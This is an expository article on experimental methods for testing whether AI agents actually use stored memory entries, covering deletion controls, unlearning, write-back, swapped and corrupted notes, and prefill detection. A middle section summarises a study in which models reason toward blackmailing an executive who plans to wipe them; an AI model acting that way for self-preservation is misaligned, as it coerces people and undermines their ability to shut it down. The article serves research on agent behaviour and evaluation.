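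The 0.11% leakage figure comes from one small model (382 million parameters) that its developers trained specifically to keep facts out of its weights. Agents generally run on far larger models that weren't trained to do this, so the figure is almost no guide to how much a typical agent would recall. The three conditions are still useful for testing any agent.

### How much ordinary models recall

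*Can Agents Truly Forget?* reports how much two ordinary models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, could answer from their weights alone. Both had received further training on 4,000 questions and answers about 200 invented authors. The researchers then asked them 200 of these questions, covering ten authors, without giving them any memory or tools. They scored each reply by the words it shared with a reference answer:

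F1 = 2 × (number of shared words) / (words in the reply + words in the reference).

Llama scored 49.8% and Qwen 43.6%. With retrieval off, the limited-memory model never scored above 7% on the same measure for any database or way of asking that Raeesi and Roed used.

The true gap is probably smaller, because the questions about authors need full-sentence answers, and a wrong sentence can share many words with the right one. One reference answer is that an author's lawyer father and zoologist mother sharpened the author's powers of observation. A reply that described a mixed urban and rural upbringing and mentioned neither profession scored 22.5%. Another reply, about a different author, scored 16.9%. The benchmark gives no score for a model that never learned about the authors, so we can't tell how much of the 49.8% reflects knowledge.

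An experimenter can also try to remove the fact from the weights with unlearning methods, which adjust the weights so that the model stops giving certain answers, but these can also damage its other knowledge. The benchmark tested three such methods. The most effective one for Llama lowered its score on the ten authors to be forgotten from 49.8% to 27.0%, but also lowered its score on the other 190 from 50.2% to 34.4%. For Qwen, the largest reduction was from 43.6% to 16.8%, while its score on the other 190 fell from 43.4% to 19.1%. An agent that has lost this much is a poor comparison for an intact one, because its behaviour might change for reasons unrelated to the target fact.

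When the researchers gave this last version of Qwen a memory store, its score on the ten authors rose from 16.8% to 30.1%. They attribute such gains to memory restoring access to the forgotten facts, but they also state that the store contained no record of those authors. If so, the gain must have another source. For example, entries about other authors may have supplied phrases that also occur in the reference answers. Giving the same store to a control model never exposed to the ten authors would show how much of the gain did not depend on remembering them.

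### Write-back

A model that can regenerate the deleted content can also save it again. After the researchers delete the Friday note, the agent may recall the usual advice from its weights during its next task and write "avoid Friday deployments" in its notes. Retrieval can then supply the advice in every later session. *Agentic Unlearning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of loop between weights and memory "backflow". In *AfterDeleteBench*, agents saved codes again from leftovers in the store, but a model that draws on its weights can write the content back even when the store has no leftovers.

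In an experiment that lasts several sessions, write-back gradually makes the deletion arm resemble the intact arm. If deleting a note lowers the postponement rate by 30 points, but the agent rewrites the note at the end of its second session, the average effect over ten sessions is only six points. Plotting the results by session would show the rate fall and then recover.

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose is to clean the store and the weights together, starting with the store. Their software blocks retrieval of the target entries, then deletes them along with derived entries that have no other source. Next, it adjusts the weights by minimising

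loss = CE(retained) + λT² · KL(forgotten).

The first term, CE, penalises wrong answers to questions the model should still be able to answer. The second, KL, measures how far the model's output on the forgotten questions is from that of an untrained model with random weights. λ sets how strongly training favours forgetting, and T controls how evenly the models spread probability over possible words. Editing the store first prevents old entries from reintroducing the target content while the model's weights are changing.

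The researchers tested the method on a medical model with a memory of 2,000 entries. The table shows how accurately the agent answered 100 questions it was supposed to forget, taken from MedQA, a collection of medical board exam questions.

| What the researchers cleaned | Accuracy on the forgotten questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 89.3% |
| The store only | 85.7% |
| The weights only | 74.3% |
| Both | 73.0% |

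Cleaning the store lowered the memory system's own accuracy on these questions from 78% to 14%, but the agent's answers hardly got worse, probably because the questions are about general medicine. The original agent scored 91.0% on similar questions it had not seen before, so it could probably have answered most of the 100 without stored notes about them. Deleting one of those notes would probably give a null result even if the agent had been reading the note every time.

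On a second exam, MedMCQA, leftover copies seem to have mattered more. Deleting only the target entries left accuracy on the forgotten questions at 88.3%. Rebuilding the whole store from the retained material, without changing the weights, lowered it to 72.0%. The agent with the rebuilt store still scored 89.7% on unseen questions, and it isn't clear why the forgotten questions were so much harder for it.

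The combined cleanup also overcorrects for a deletion experiment, because its training leaves the agent worse at the MedQA questions than an agent that had never seen them. The cleaned agent scored 73% on those questions, while an agent with no exposure to them would presumably score around 91%, as the original did on unseen questions. Many researchers also couldn't run this training, because they have no access to the weights of the models they study.

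Freezing writes is simpler, and lets the agent read its notes during the test but not add to them. This prevents write-back whether the content comes from the weights or the surroundings. Agents that need to take notes during a long task can keep writing if the researchers restore the memory store between sessions, as they would to stop an agent from reusing a recovered code. Researchers should apply the same rule to both arms. Wang and colleagues illustrate write-back with a case study but don't measure its frequency, so it is unclear how often it would occur without these precautions.

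### Rediscovery during the test

Cloos and colleagues print the transcript of a rediscovery in the Eko experiments. A newcomer had one hour to build as many five-block towers as possible. It built two, worked out that 12 blocks weren't enough for a third, and declared the goal met. The software kept prompting it to continue, so it explored the island and carried the rock down from a plateau. It then noticed a thirteenth block. It suspected the rock and threw it hard to see if more blocks would appear, and they did. By the end of the transcript, it had built five towers and was planning a sixth.

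If this run had been in Agent 2's deletion arm, the score of five would have been close to the intact arm's average of six, and the researchers might have concluded that the notes on rock-shattering made little difference. But only two of the 13 newcomers built more than two towers, so rediscovery within the hour was uncommon. The drop from six towers to two suggests that Agent 2 also rarely, if ever, rediscovered the technique.

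A longer test could have given a different answer. If about two in 13 agents rediscover the technique each hour, and the rate stays constant, the share that have found it after T hours is

1 − (11/13)^T.

This comes to 15% after one hour, 57% after five and 81% after ten. The estimate is rough because it rests on two agents, but it agrees with the original 30 hours, when almost all of the 13 agents found the technique. The effect of deleting the notes therefore depends partly on how long the researchers let the agent run.

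Some skills are easy enough to learn within the hour. Cloos and colleagues suggest this may be why newcomers matched experienced agents at building the tallest single column. Deleting notes about such a skill would probably not visibly change the final score, even if the agent had been using them.

The newcomers' rate of discovery only roughly predicts what an agent in the deletion arm will do, because that agent keeps its other notes. These can help, for instance by saving time on the rest of the task, or they can discourage the agent from looking. Agent 12 had written that jumping was useless for climbing and that it shouldn't waste time trying to get onto the raised platforms. It never got onto one, either in its 30 hours or in the later tests, although other agents regularly climbed them by jumping. An edit that removed a climbing technique but left a note like this might make the technique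 seem harder to rediscover than it is.

Measuring how long the agent takes can reveal an effect that the final outcome doesn't show. The researchers scored each run by the time left on the clock. Agent 1 took 60 seconds to land a block on the Spire with the notes and 19 minutes without them. If the researchers had recorded only whether it landed a block within the hour, both results would have counted as successes.

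Researchers who use time as an outcome need a rule for runs in which the agent never succeeds. Leaving them out would make the deletion arm look faster than it was, because only the quick recoveries would count. Cloos and colleagues gave such runs a score of zero, the same as if the agent had succeeded at the last moment. That is reasonable for comparing ranks, as they did, but an average would understate the delay. Researchers could also report the share of runs that have recovered after five minutes, ten minutes and so on. In the Friday example, time could be measured as the number of steps the agent takes before it decides to postpone.

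### Removing an idea until it stays away

Researchers who study the reasoning that models write before they answer face a similar problem. When they delete a sentence to see if it mattered, the model writes the same idea again a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that removes the idea repeatedly until it stops reappearing, and only then measures the effect.

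Their main example is a fictional scenario in which an AI assistant reads company email and learns that an executive plans to wipe it at five o'clock and is having an affair. For each of four models, the researchers collected 20 pieces of reasoning that ended in blackmail. They then cut the text at each sentence and had the model continue from that point 100 times.

To measure how persistent a sentence is, they remove it and let the model write a new continuation. If the continuation contains a sentence close enough in meaning to the original, they cut the text there and let the model continue again. The resilience of the sentence is the number of times its content comes back before a continuation without it. Writing S for the original sentence, numbering the continuations from zero, and calling the sentences of continuation k T₁, T₂ and so on,

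resilience(S) = the smallest k for which sim(S, Tⱼ) ≤ τ for every j.

Here sim measures similarity in meaning, and τ is a threshold that the researchers set at the median similarity. They also cap the number of rounds.

They then measure the effect using only the continuations in which the idea never returned:

effect(S) = D_KL[ p(A′ | no later sentence resembles S) ‖ p(A) ].

A is the model's final action when the sentence is present, and A′ is its action after the sentence is removed. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same.

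When the researchers replaced each sentence without checking whether its content returned later, all types of sentence seemed about equally important. When they required the content to stay absent, sentences that formed a plan stood out as more important. Statements about the model's own survival usually disappeared after one to four rounds, and their effect was a divergence of only about 0.001 to 0.003. A fifty-fifty outcome that shifts by two to four percentage points produces a divergence of about that size.

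The same approach could work for stored memory. Researchers would delete an entry, run the agent, and watch its reasoning and new notes for the deleted content. Each time it appeared, they would return the agent and its surroundings to the moment before and let it continue again. The number of returns would show how persistent the information is. The effect of the entry would then be

Δ*(e) = Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S without e, in runs where its content never returns),

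with S standing for the memory store again. A difference between averages also shows the direction of the effect, which the divergence does not. An advantage of this method is that the agent itself writes all of the new text, so nothing in it should look out of place.

Deleting a memory entry differs in some ways from deleting a sentence of a model's reasoning. The model may write a different sentence each time it continues, but a company's scheduler will list the same backup job each time the agent opens it. If the agent keeps recovering the deleted content from a file, researchers have to block access to the file.

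Analyzing only the runs in which the content never returns can also bias the comparison. A Friday agent that never looks at the backup schedule may check very little in general, and it may go ahead with the deployment for that reason. Researchers should therefore also report the ordinary deletion effect and the share of runs in which the content returned.

Information can also influence an agent without appearing in anything it writes. In another experiment, Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. They picked 40 questions on which the hint worked and, for each, reasoning from the model that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then gave parts of this reasoning to the same model without the hint. The model chose the hinted answer more often as it received more of the reasoning. Searching the reasoning for the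 hint would not have revealed this influence. Notes that an agent wrote while the deleted entry was in its context might carry that entry's influence in the same way.

The method also requires a lot of computing, as its developers acknowledge. Continuing a piece of reasoning 100 times is feasible, but repeating an hour-long run like Eko's 100 times would take days for each entry.

### Controls, and how to read a null result

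The simplest check for re-derivation is a no-memory baseline, where researchers run the same tasks with an empty store. If the Friday agent still postpones 84% of deployments, its notes can't be the main reason. Researchers can also run the baseline with and without access to the company's systems. Without access, the agent can only use recall and inference, so any additional postponements with access point to rediscovery. A never-exposed control instead keeps the rest of the agent's memory, so it also shows how the other notes affect re-derivation.

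For agents that can run commands, emptying the store is safer than switching retrieval off, because they might still open the files themselves.

Researchers who can choose the target fact should pick one that the model can't know, guess or look up. An invented fact should also be arbitrary, like the codes in *AfterDeleteBench*, because a model could easily guess that an invented company runs its backups at night. If the fact is about the computer system, the agent can also check it. If the Tuesday backup doesn't exist, the agent may look at the scheduler and reject the note, and if it does exist, the agent may find it without the note. A client's request for no releases on Tuesdays avoids both problems, provided that the agent can't contact the client. Researchers can test their choice with the no-memory baseline, where the agent should hardly ever postpone the release.

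With these precautions, researchers learn how agents use arbitrary facts, but agents may use notes that agree with common advice differently. To learn about the original Friday note, researchers have to test that note and accept that the agent can work out some of its content without it.

If the agent can recover a deleted note's information from its weights or surroundings, a null result doesn't show that it ignored the note when it was there. The deletion arm shows what the agent does without the note, but the agent may reach the same decision by a different route in the intact arm. It might follow the note when the note is in its context, and otherwise fall back on general advice or look up the schedule. In the formula Δ(e) = p(1 − q), the effect approaches zero as q approaches one, however large p is.

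Even when q is below one, the data may constrain p very little. With 200 runs in each arm, the 95% margin of error on the five-point Friday difference is about 6.5 points, so the true effect could be anything from zero to about 11 points. Dividing by 1 − q = 0.15 puts p anywhere between zero and roughly three-quarters, so the agent might never use the note or might act on it in most runs. In the Tuesday version, the same number of runs would put p between about a quarter and two-fifths.

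To test whether the agent uses the note when it is available, researchers can edit the note to contradict what the model would otherwise assume. They might change it to say that the backup has moved to Tuesdays and that Friday deployments are now safe. If the agent starts releasing on Fridays and holding back on Tuesdays, it is following the note, because its training gives it no reason to behave that way. But because the edited note contradicts common advice, the model may be more likely to discount it than the original, so a failure to follow it would be harder to interpret.

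The steps an agent takes before it decides also provide evidence, and examining them does not require changing the note's content. Suppose both arms postpone equally often, but agents in the intact arm do so as soon as they have read the note, while agents in the deletion arm open the scheduler first. The note probably made it unnecessary for agents in the intact arm to check the scheduler.

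## Whether an entry's content or its mere presence does the work

Leftover copies and re-derivation mostly make null results misleading. Positive results can mislead too, because deleting an entry removes more than the information in it. When researchers delete the Friday note, the agent's context also gets shorter, and the agent may lose a heading, an example of how to lay out a note, and a cue that it has relevant experience to draw on. Any of these changes could affect its behaviour. If behaviour changes, the entry made a difference, but the agent may not have used the information in it.

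If researchers also test a replacement e′ with the same form but none of the relevant information, the deletion effect splits into a content effect and a presence effect:

Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S without e) = [Ȳ(S) − Ȳ(S with e′)] + [Ȳ(S with e′) − Ȳ(S without e)].

Suppose that deleting the Friday note had lowered the postponement rate from 90% to 20%, and that agents with a meaningless note in its place had postponed 75% of deployments. Only 15 of the 70 percentage points would then come from the note's content. This calculation works only if the replacement note is neutral. If its text misleads the agent, the 75% figure changes, and the calculation wrongly counts that change as an effect of losing the original content.

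### Six ways to damage an entry

Zhao and colleagues built their study of stored experience around such replacements. They call an agent faithful to its experience if altering the experience changes what the agent does. Their four frameworks store different things:

- ExpeL gathers experience in advance and supplies both records of successful attempts and lessons drawn from past attempts.
- Dynamic Cheatsheet also supplies both, but updates them as the agent works.
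- G-Memory serves teams of agents. It supplies lessons and two kinds of raw entry, one from a curated collection and one that the agents record themselves.
- ReasoningBank supplies only condensed entries, each with a title, a one-sentence description and up to five sentences of advice.

Four of the nine environments test question answering, two test mathematics, two involve websites, and one simulates household tasks in text. The researchers used six kinds of edit.

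| Edit | Type of entry | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal | Both | No entry and no heading |
| Empty | Both | The heading with nothing under it |
| Shuffle | Raw | The same steps in random order |
| Corrupt | Condensed | The advice with some words garbled |
| Irrelevant | Both | A record or statements unrelated to the task |
| Filler | Condensed | Strings of symbols such as "$$$ ###" |

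The researchers' printed example shows that some of these edits are imperfect controls. The original advice has two items totaling 54 words, and the first is to look up the exact name when search results are ambiguous. The irrelevant version has 12 words, half of them about literary genres, so the edit changes length as well as relevance. The corrupted version still clearly includes the instruction to look up the exact name, so an agent that followed it could do as well as before. Unchanged performance under this edit is therefore weak evidence that the agent ignored the advice.

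The irrelevant raw record has the opposite problem, because an agent that imitated it might do worse than one with no record. It combines a question about someone's birthplace with searches for two mathematicians and the final answer "yes".

### What the edits did

In ExpeL and Dynamic Cheatsheet, removing the raw entries substantially lowered success on most tasks. Emptying the entries or replacing them with irrelevant records had a similar effect. Empty entries can't mislead an agent much, so misleading replacements are probably not the main reason for these drops. Most edits to condensed entries made little or no difference.

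The clearest figures come from G-Memory with the model Qwen3-235B-A22B on 134 household tasks. The system succeeded on 105 tasks (78.4%) with its memory intact, 64 (47.8%) when irrelevant records replaced the curated ones, and 104 (77.6%) when filler symbols replaced the lessons. The comparison isn't quite fair, because irrelevant records can mislead an agent in a way that filler symbols can't. The raw records may also have contained much of what was in the lessons. Emptying the records that the agents had made themselves lowered the success rate by 6.8 points, or nine tasks, which could be chance.

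On some question-answering tests, even the raw entries made no clear difference. The next table gives ExpeL's correct answers out of 100 with two sizes of Qwen3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, two tests whose questions require combining several facts.

| Edit | 2Wiki, 32B | MuSiQue, 32B | 2Wiki, 14B | MuSiQue, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 48 | 60 | 37 |
| Raw: empty | 65 | 43 | 58 | 42 |
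| Raw: shuffle | 63 | 46 | 55 | 42 |
| Raw: irrelevant | 63 | 47 | 60 | 41 |
| Condensed: empty | 63 | 47 | 60 | 34 |
| Condensed: corrupt | 64 | 44 | 58 | 44 |
| Condensed: irrelevant | 65 | 45 | 59 | 40 |
| Condensed: filler | 64 | 45 | 56 | 44 |

Of the 28 scores with an edit, 13 are higher than the corresponding score without one, 13 are lower and two are equal. No difference exceeds seven questions. We would expect this if the edits did nothing and the scores varied by chance, although 100 questions are too few to rule out small effects.

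### The ReasoningBank puzzle

Condensed entries might have a weak effect only because agents prefer the raw entries next to them. ReasoningBank supplies no raw entries, so it can be used to check this. Zhao and colleagues tested ReasoningBank with Gemini-2.5-Flash on four groups of tasks from WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Removing the lessons lowered success in all four groups. But corrupting the lessons, or replacing them with irrelevant text or filler, barely lowered success and sometimes raised it slightly. Two Qwen3 models and Gemini-3-Pro showed much the same pattern.

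A researcher who had only deleted the lessons would have concluded that the agent was using the advice in them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from superficial features, such as the presence of a block of text in that place. Perhaps a heading that labels the text as relevant experience makes the model plan more carefully, but the study doesn't test this.

The evidence that removing an entry matters is stronger than the evidence that its content doesn't. Even the whole memory has a modest benefit. In Google Research's *ReasoningBank*, agents with the memory outperformed agents without it by 8.3% on WebArena. Each of the four groups has between 106 and 187 tasks, so if we treat the arms as independent samples, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two success rates is roughly 10 to 13 points. Content could therefore account for half of the benefit without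 being clearly detectable in any one group.

Other experiments have found that an entry's content has a large effect. In the coding-agent experiment described earlier, notes from the wrong task were little better than blank ones. The agent's own notes recorded its progress on its current task, which it couldn't easily replace with general knowledge, whereas ReasoningBank's lessons are general strategies from other tasks.

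### Why the lessons' content seemed not to matter

Zhao and colleagues offer three explanations. The first is that many lessons are too vague to guide behaviour or don't fit the task. To study this, they examined tasks that the agent completed without lessons but failed with them. For the two Qwen3 models, they attributed 61% to 87% of these failures, depending on the website, to lessons that distracted the agent from its goal.

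In one such case, a user asked what refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022, including shipping. The agent noted that one of its lessons advised against opening an order's details if the total was already visible. It followed this advice, reported $2,126.32, and failed. Without the lessons, it opened the order, found a total of $365.42 including $15 for shipping, and succeeded.

This agent clearly didn't ignore the lesson. The example points to a rival explanation, that lessons change behaviour but help on some tasks and hurt on others. Suppose an agent given filler completes 40 of 100 tasks. Real lessons let it complete eight more but make it fail seven of the original 40. Its score rises by only one point, even though the lessons changed the outcome of 15 tasks. Zhao and colleagues define faithfulness in terms of behaviour, but they measure it mainly through success rates, which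 can't distinguish this agent from one that never reads its lessons.

Counting the tasks gained and lost would help tell them apart. Some outcomes also change by chance, so researchers would need to run the unedited condition twice and count how many outcomes differ.

The second explanation is a bias towards local context. The researchers estimated the influence of each part of the context on the model's output from the size of the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the input changed slightly. In ExpeL, the lessons had little influence in any layer, the raw records had moderate influence, and the record of the current attempt dominated the later layers.

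However, the researchers took these measurements just before the agent's final action. A lesson about how to search matters most at the start of a task. By the end, the agent would already have run the searches that the lesson recommended, so the lesson's influence would be part of the record of the current attempt. Measuring influence at every step would be a fairer test.

The third explanation is that the model can do some tasks without help. This only partly fits the question-answering results. With its memory intact, the larger model answered fewer than half of the MuSiQue questions, which left plenty of room for useful entries to help. The agent could also search Wikipedia for facts, at least in the printed example, and neither test includes a condition without memory. This explanation can't account for the ReasoningBank result, because if the model didn't need help, removing the lessons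 would have made no difference. The first two explanations give reasons for the agent to disregard a lesson's content, but they also don't explain why it does better with a meaningless lesson than with none.

### Details lost before the experiment began

The model may also have left out the useful detail when it wrote the lesson. Replacing the lesson with filler then wouldn't hurt the agent's performance, even if the agent read every word. In the Friday example, a log line might record that a release failed because the backup job had locked the database, while the lesson drawn from it is only to be careful with releases. Deleting that lesson would probably change nothing, but that wouldn't mean the agent ignores lessons in general.

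Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, show how much the writing step can harm performance. They chose 19 visual puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory, gave it the correct solutions, and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. By the tenth round, it solved only 53% of the same puzzles. When the model wrote lessons from the whole set of solutions at once, it still solved them all. On a wider set of 33 puzzles, average accuracy over ten repeats fell from 58.5% without memory to 38.5% with lessons updated over ten passes. One cause the researchers identify is that a lesson can lose the conditions under which it applies.

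These results support the idea that condensed entries are often poor. They also suggest that agents follow these entries, since a model that ignored its lessons should have kept solving the puzzles. The presence of lessons in the context can't by itself explain the damage, because the lessons written in one pass did no harm.

Zhao and colleagues argue that poor summaries can't fully explain why models respond little to edits of condensed entries. In ExpeL, each model writes the lessons that it later reads, so larger models should have better lessons. Yet six Qwen3 models, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, all responded little to these edits. This is only weak evidence against the lost-detail explanation, because Zhang and colleagues found the problem in GPT-5.4, which is presumably far more capable than any of the six, and because a larger model may also need advice less.

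A direct test would give one group of agents the original lesson and another group the same lesson with the missing detail restored from the raw record. The researchers would then replace each version with filler. If filler changes behaviour only in the second group, the information was lost when the lesson was written. If it changes behaviour in neither group, the agents may be failing to use what they read, or they may not need it.

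### Perturbed entries and unrelated edits

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, adds a perturbed condition to the usual comparison. The method, Causal Memory Intervention, has the model answer a question with no memory, with one entry, and with an altered version of that entry. It then computes two differences between the scores:

utility(e) = Y(e alone) − Y(no memory)

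stability(e) = Y(e alone) − Y(altered e alone).

Srivastava tested the method with GPT-4.1 on 87 questions about long conversations. Each question came with a small store of useful, irrelevant and, in some cases, false entries. On a scale from 0 to 1, useful entries had an average utility of 0.307 and an average stability of 0.027. The altered entries therefore still raised the score by 0.280 (0.307 − 0.027), about 91% of the original benefit.

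The irrelevant entries had an average utility of −0.009, so entries helped only when they were relevant, and their content must have mattered. Taken alone, the small stability figure resembles the ReasoningBank result, in which altered lessons worked nearly as well as real ones. But the figure is probably small because the alteration left the key facts readable. The paper doesn't specify the alteration, so we can't check.

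The term "stability" is also confusing, because an entry that loses its whole benefit when altered gets a high score. The method keeps an entry if its utility is positive and its stability is zero or more, so it keeps entries whose benefit disappears when they are altered, although the paper says the rule excludes them. A large drop in benefit is evidence that content matters, provided that the alteration removes the relevant content and little else.

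The unrelated edit from the Emma example is a different kind of control called a sham edit, which matches the real edit in kind and size but leaves the relevant content untouched. The automated tester in *When Correct Memory Goes Wrong* starts both runs from separate copies of the same store, so nothing the agent writes during one run can affect the other. Where retrieval is visible, the tester also checks whether the entries that support the answer still reach the context.

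Unrelated edits sometimes change the outcome. When the researchers removed them from the tester's set of edits, it found fewer distinct failures, although other kinds of edit contributed more. The tester searches for failures, so these counts don't show how often a sham edit would change the outcome of an ordinary experiment.

In the Friday example, researchers could delete a note of the same length about expense claims. Suppose this lowers the postponement rate from 90% to 80%, while deleting the Friday note lowers it to 20%. Ten of the 70 points might then come from disturbing the store, leaving 60 that are specific to the Friday note. Deleting an unrelated warning instead would help show whether the agent is cautious because it has many warnings. Researchers can't tell from either deletion how much of the 60 points comes from the Friday note's content, because both leave the whole note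 in place. To find out, they need to replace the note itself.

### Copying a similar record

Agents seem to use raw entries partly as examples to imitate. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied three agents that retrieve past requests paired with the agent's outputs. One writes code to query health records, one plans a car's path, and one identifies network attacks. The more closely a new task resembled the retrieved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output. The researchers call this experience-following.

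The correlation alone doesn't prove copying, since similar tasks often have similar correct answers. A further experiment with the driving agent provides better evidence. The researchers let it retrieve the same records but replaced the stored outputs with correct ones. Its performance immediately differed from that of the agent using its own, imperfect outputs. Both versions had records of the same past tasks in their contexts, so the content of the stored outputs caused the difference.

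The driving agent also did worse with more records when many of them were bad. With a fixed set of 180 correct records, it succeeded in 40.5% of cases. When it saved every attempt, it ended with 2,125 records and succeeded in 32.5%. When it saved only attempts that passed a strict check, it succeeded in 50.9%. It retrieved one record per task under all three policies, so the mere presence of a record can't explain these differences.

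Experience-following makes the effect of deleting a record depend on how similar the test tasks are to it, so researchers should test on both similar and dissimilar tasks. It can also lead an agent to copy the action in a record without using the reason for it. For example, an agent that logged moving a Friday release to Monday because of a backup may postpone the next release only because it postponed the last one. Researchers can test for this by changing only the recorded reason, for example to a manager's absence that has since ended. If the agent postpones as often as before, it was probably copying the action.

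### Swapping the content

The best control for content is to replace the entry with an equally plausible alternative that should lead to a different action. If the agent takes that action, the reason can't be the entry's length, headings or mere presence, because both versions share them.

A fair swap needs two alternatives that the model has no reason to choose between. The client's request suggested earlier is suitable. One version of the note says that the client wants no releases on Tuesdays, and the other says the same about Wednesdays. Researchers test each version on both days, along with an arm that has a filler note and an arm that has no note. The following postponement rates are invented:

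| Note in the store | Tuesday releases | Wednesday releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Filler | 15% | 15% |
| No releases on Tuesdays | 70% | 25% |
| No releases on Wednesdays | 25% | 70% |

Adding the Tuesday note raises the postponement rate for Tuesday releases by 60 points. Five of these come from having any note, since filler raises the rate from 10% to 15%. Another ten come from having a restriction on releases, even one that names the wrong day. The remaining 45 depend on the day in the note. If both versions of the note had produced a 70% rate on both days, the agent would be treating any restriction as a reason to wait, whatever day it named.

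Researchers have to make the same change in every copy of the information, or the store will contain contradictions. The new text must also look plausible in context, because an agent that finds it suspicious may disregard it. A swap tests only the detail that differs between the two versions, so an agent that ignores the day could still respond to the client's name.

Lessons are harder to swap than facts, because researchers first have to find an action that one lesson recommends and another advises against. In the refund case, they could replace the advice against opening an order's details with advice to always open them, then count how often the agent opens them. That count would show whether the agent follows the lesson, even if both versions lead to the same number of correct refunds.

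## Edits that look wrong to the model

Swapping an entry's content works as a control only if the agent treats the new text as an ordinary part of its memory. If the text looks odd, the agent may ignore it, restore the old information, or start checking the rest of its memory. A deletion can look odd too, because other text in the store often refers to the missing entry. In either case, the researchers measure the agent's reaction to the edit along with the effect of losing the information.

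### What an edit can clash with

An edit can conflict with anything the agent is able to compare it with:

- **Other entries.** If researchers change the backup day in the Friday note to Tuesday, an old log line about a failed Friday release contradicts it.
- **References and dates.** The template for Eko's semantic file suggests an index with one line per topic, so deleting a topic can leave an index line that points to nothing. Each event in Eko's log has a timestamp, and deleting several in a row can leave an unexplained gap.
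- **The agent's own style.** The same template tells agents to keep dates out of the semantic file and to label claims as verified or as hypotheses. A handwritten note with a date and no label would stand out.
- **The current conversation.** If researchers edit the store during a session, the agent's context may still contain the original note or the evidence for it.
- **The environment.** The company's scheduler lists a Friday backup whatever the note contains.
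- **What the model learned in training.** A note recommending Friday afternoon as the best time to deploy contradicts common advice.

Erasing every mention of a technique doesn't prevent all of these conflicts, because an entry can record a technique's results without naming the technique. In its fourth hour, one Eko agent spelled its name with 31 cubes, although the island starts with only 12. If researchers erased rock-shattering from its files but left a record of the 31 cubes, its memory would contain no explanation for the other 19.

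### Errors in both directions

Suppose the agent notices that something is wrong in a share s of the runs with the edited store. Let b be its average score when it accepts the edit and r its average score when it notices the problem. The measured effect is then

Ȳ(S) − [(1 − s)b + sr],

whereas the researchers want to know Ȳ(S) − b.

Suppose a Friday agent postpones 90% of deployments with its memory intact and would postpone 20% if it accepted the deletion. If it notices the deletion in half of its runs and, out of caution, still postpones 90% of the time in those runs, the deletion arm averages 55%. The measured effect is then 35 percentage points instead of 70. If it notices in nearly every run, the effect almost disappears, and the researchers get a false null result.

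The same caution can produce a false positive. Suppose the researchers instead count how often the agent carries out a routine release without asking for confirmation, and they delete a note that has no influence on this. With the note in place, the agent goes ahead in 80% of runs. After the deletion, it notices a gap in its records in half of the runs and goes ahead in only 20% of those. The rate in the other half stays at 80%, so the average falls to 50% and the note wrongly appears to have a 30-point effect.

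When an edit makes the agent suspicious, the agent's added caution hides the edit's real effect if the experiment scores a cautious behaviour, and creates a false effect if it scores a bold one. Researchers should therefore work out what a suspicious agent would do on their task before they run the experiment.

### Corrupted notes in CORAL

In *Don't Lose the Thread*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) corrupted entries in an agent's notes by hand, at different points in otherwise successful runs, to see whether the agent would notice. Their system, CORAL, lets a web-search agent keep a plan and a list of verified facts. The agent can also reset its context, which discards its search results and reasoning and keeps only its instructions, the question and these notes.

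When an edit changed the plan just after the agent had written it, the agent followed the new plan to the end. The agent often noticed a change to a fact it had established several steps earlier, but it never recovered from a change to a fact it had written down before a reset.

Zhu and colleagues explain the pattern by the evidence the agent has at each point. Just after planning, the agent has gathered nothing that could contradict the plan. In the middle of a task, its context still contains the web pages that established a fact, but after a reset they are gone. The researchers call corruption after a reset undetectable in principle. That seems too strong, because an agent with a search tool could look the fact up again. More likely, nothing prompted it to do so. The researchers suggest storing a pointer to the source with each fact so that the agent can recheck it.

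The probe is qualitative, and the researchers don't name the model. They also report no counts, so we can't tell what rate they mean by "often". The edits differed in content as well as timing, since the early one changed a plan and the other two changed facts. A web page can contradict a fact but usually not a plan, so the agent might also have accepted an altered plan later in the task.

Most memory-deletion experiments edit the store between sessions, when the agent has lost its earlier conversation, as it does after a reset in CORAL. This makes the edit harder to notice, unless the store also contains evidence of it. An agent like Eko can check its log of past events at any time. If researchers edit a lesson but not the log, the agent's situation is closer to the mid-task condition, in which it often caught the change.

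### Whether models recognise inserted text

More precise measurements come from research on prefilling, which means writing part of a model's side of a conversation for it. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell that someone has done this. They wrote 1,527 questions about everyday preferences, such as indie games or blockbuster games, and kept those that a model answered the same way in seven different wordings. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652 questions. The researchers then inserted text in three ways:

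- **Thinking:** the beginning of the model's reasoning, cut off in mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer:** roughly the first 25 words of its reply, also cut off.
- **Past round:** a complete earlier reply, after which the user asks for a final answer.

The experiment measured two reactions to inserted text. Detection means that the model, when asked afterwards, answers that some of its earlier text was not its own. Resistance means that its final answer differs from the position in the inserted text. The table gives the results for Opus 4.5 when the inserted text argued against its usual preference.

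| Inserted text | Detected | Resisted but did not detect | Detected but did not resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking | 34% | 25% | 11% |
| Direct answer | 35% | 12% | 28% |
| Past round | 9% | 28% | 4% |

The past-round condition is the most like reading a memory entry, because the model reads a finished text instead of continuing an unfinished one. In that condition, Opus 4.5 abandoned the inserted answer far more often than it identified the answer as foreign. Across all models and conditions, the correlation between detecting an insertion and resisting it was only 0.08.

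Resistance is also easy to miss in a transcript. When Opus 4.5 resisted an answer inserted into a past round, about half of its replies gave its usual preference without mentioning the inserted answer. In other replies, it treated the inserted answer as its own mistake. One explained that the first answer had leaned towards what sounded good socially. An agent could correct an edited note in the same way, without suspecting that someone had edited it.

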